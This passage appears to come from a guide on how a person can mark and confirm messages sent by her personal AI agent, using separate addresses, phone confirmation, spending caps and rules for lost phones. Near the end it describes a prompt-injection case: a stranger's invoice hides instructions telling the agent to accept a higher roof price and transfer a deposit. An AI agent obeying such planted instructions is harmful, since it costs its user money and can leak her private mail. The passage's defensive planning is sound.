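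The agent can gain access to the phone later, when an update turns on message syncing or Ruth connects a new app. She can test for this by having a friend text the phone, then asking the agent what the message said. If the agent quotes it, the phone is no longer separate. If the agent says it can't see any messages, she still needs to check the settings.

### Telling people in advance

The builder needs to know Ruth's rules before a doubtful message arrives. An email that reads "My agent handles prices now, so there's no need to phone" could have come from the agent. Ruth should tell him in person what the agent may and may not agree to, and which number to call. They could also write into the roofing contract that a new price doesn't count until she has confirmed it by phone.

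Telling everyone the details carries some risk. A fraudster who knows that Ruth confirms only prices over £500 will ask for £490. She can tell the builder about the £500 threshold and tell everyone else only that her agent has its own address.

They also need to agree on what an unmarked email means. Suppose Ruth's account sends the builder 100 emails, 30 from her and 70 from the agent. If they treat every email without a code as the agent's, and she forgets the code on 10% of hers, he makes three unnecessary phone calls. If they treat every email without a label as Ruth's, and the agent omits its label 1% of the time, he mistakes 0.7 of the agent's emails for hers on average. Relying on labels is therefore better only if one such mistake is less bad for him than about four unnecessary phone calls (3 / 0.7). Labels may be good enough for an email about parking, but not for one about a £6,400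 roof.

Ruth can't make such an agreement with a stranger on Marketplace, who will assume that she wrote whatever her account sends. Her best option is to make that assumption true by labelling the agent's messages or sending every message herself. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta, Stripe, Walmart and others are developing an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses. If the standard lets people state their rules in a common format, Ruth may not have to explain hers to each shop, but it won't help her with private buyers.

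### When a marker is lost or exposed

If Ruth loses her phone, she can't confirm anything until she gets another. If the agent has been able to read the phone's messages all along, somebody else may be able to confirm in her name, and her earlier confirmations are in doubt too. Once she discovers this, she and the builder should recheck everything since the last date when they know the phone was safe.

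The principal and her contacts need to decide in advance how she can replace a lost phone, because an honest person and a thief would both write, "I've lost my phone, here's my new number."

A good rule is to make cancelling easy and restoring hard. The builder should stop relying on the phone if anyone tells him it is lost, even in an email from Ruth's agent. A false warning loses him a day, but a false replacement number could cost thousands of pounds, so he should accept a new number only in person. The same rule applies to keys, and if Ruth has already registered a spare, she doesn't need an emergency procedure that an impostor could also use.

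If Ruth stops using an agent, cancelling its current access may not be enough. South warns that a revoked agent can keep its registration and its trusted relationships with other services. Ruth should also delete the agent's accounts, forwarding rules and saved passwords, and tell the builder to ignore messages from its address.

### A plan for email, chat, Marketplace and the bank

Suppose Ruth's agent handles her email, her chats, her Marketplace sales and some of her banking. She could set it up as follows:

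- **Email:** The agent can read her mailbox but sends only from its own address.
- **Chat:** It posts from an account called "Ruth's agent" and can't post from hers.
- **Marketplace:** It drafts replies, but Ruth reads and sends them, because buyers see only one name. If the settings don't allow this, she answers buyers herself.
- **Bank:** It can see her balance but has no password. It buys supplies with a prepaid card that never holds more than £500.
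- **Confirmations:** She keeps an old phone that the agent has never used, and gives the builder its number in person.

The table shows what each kind of statement then requires.

| Statement | Marker | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a quote or arranging a visit | None; it comes from the agent's address or account | People have to learn a second address | The agent misunderstands her and wastes someone's time |
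| Ordering supplies up to £500 | None from Ruth; the supplier knows the agent's limits and takes payment with the order | One conversation with the supplier | The agent orders the wrong thing, or the supplier gives it credit |
| Agreeing to a new price with the builder | He phones the old phone and reads out the email | Five minutes, and perhaps an afternoon's wait | Ruth says yes without listening |
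| "I've read this", an apology or condolences | She sends it from her own address | She has to write it, or at least read it | She sends the agent's draft unread, or a thief uses her mailbox |
| Giving a Marketplace buyer her address or telling him she is in | She sends it herself | A minute per message, and perhaps a lost sale | The buyer can't tell that she sent it |
| Paying from her bank account | A card-reader code for the exact amount and account | Two minutes | She copies the account number from a forged invoice |
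| Changing her phone number, her bank details or the agent's limits | She tells people in person | A visit | Somebody in a hurry makes an exception |

In a week with two calls from the builder, one bank payment and four messages to buyers, these markers would take Ruth about 16 minutes. The wait for an answer is probably a greater burden, and it falls mostly on other people.

Suppose a stranger's invoice contains hidden instructions to accept a price of £6,900 for the roof and transfer a £2,000 deposit to a new account. If the agent obeys, the acceptance comes from the agent's address and contains a new price, so the builder phones Ruth. The agent can't make the transfer without her password or card reader, but it could still spend the £500 on the card. The plan also protects her statements much more than her privacy, so the agent could forward her private emails to the stranger.

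It might work better to instruct the agent to put £6,900 in a draft for Ruth to send. But she might not notice the figure and send the email from her own address. The builder should phone her about any new price, whichever address it comes from, so that she hears "£6,900" before he starts work. If she said yes again, she would have adopted the price, and he would be entitled to rely on it.
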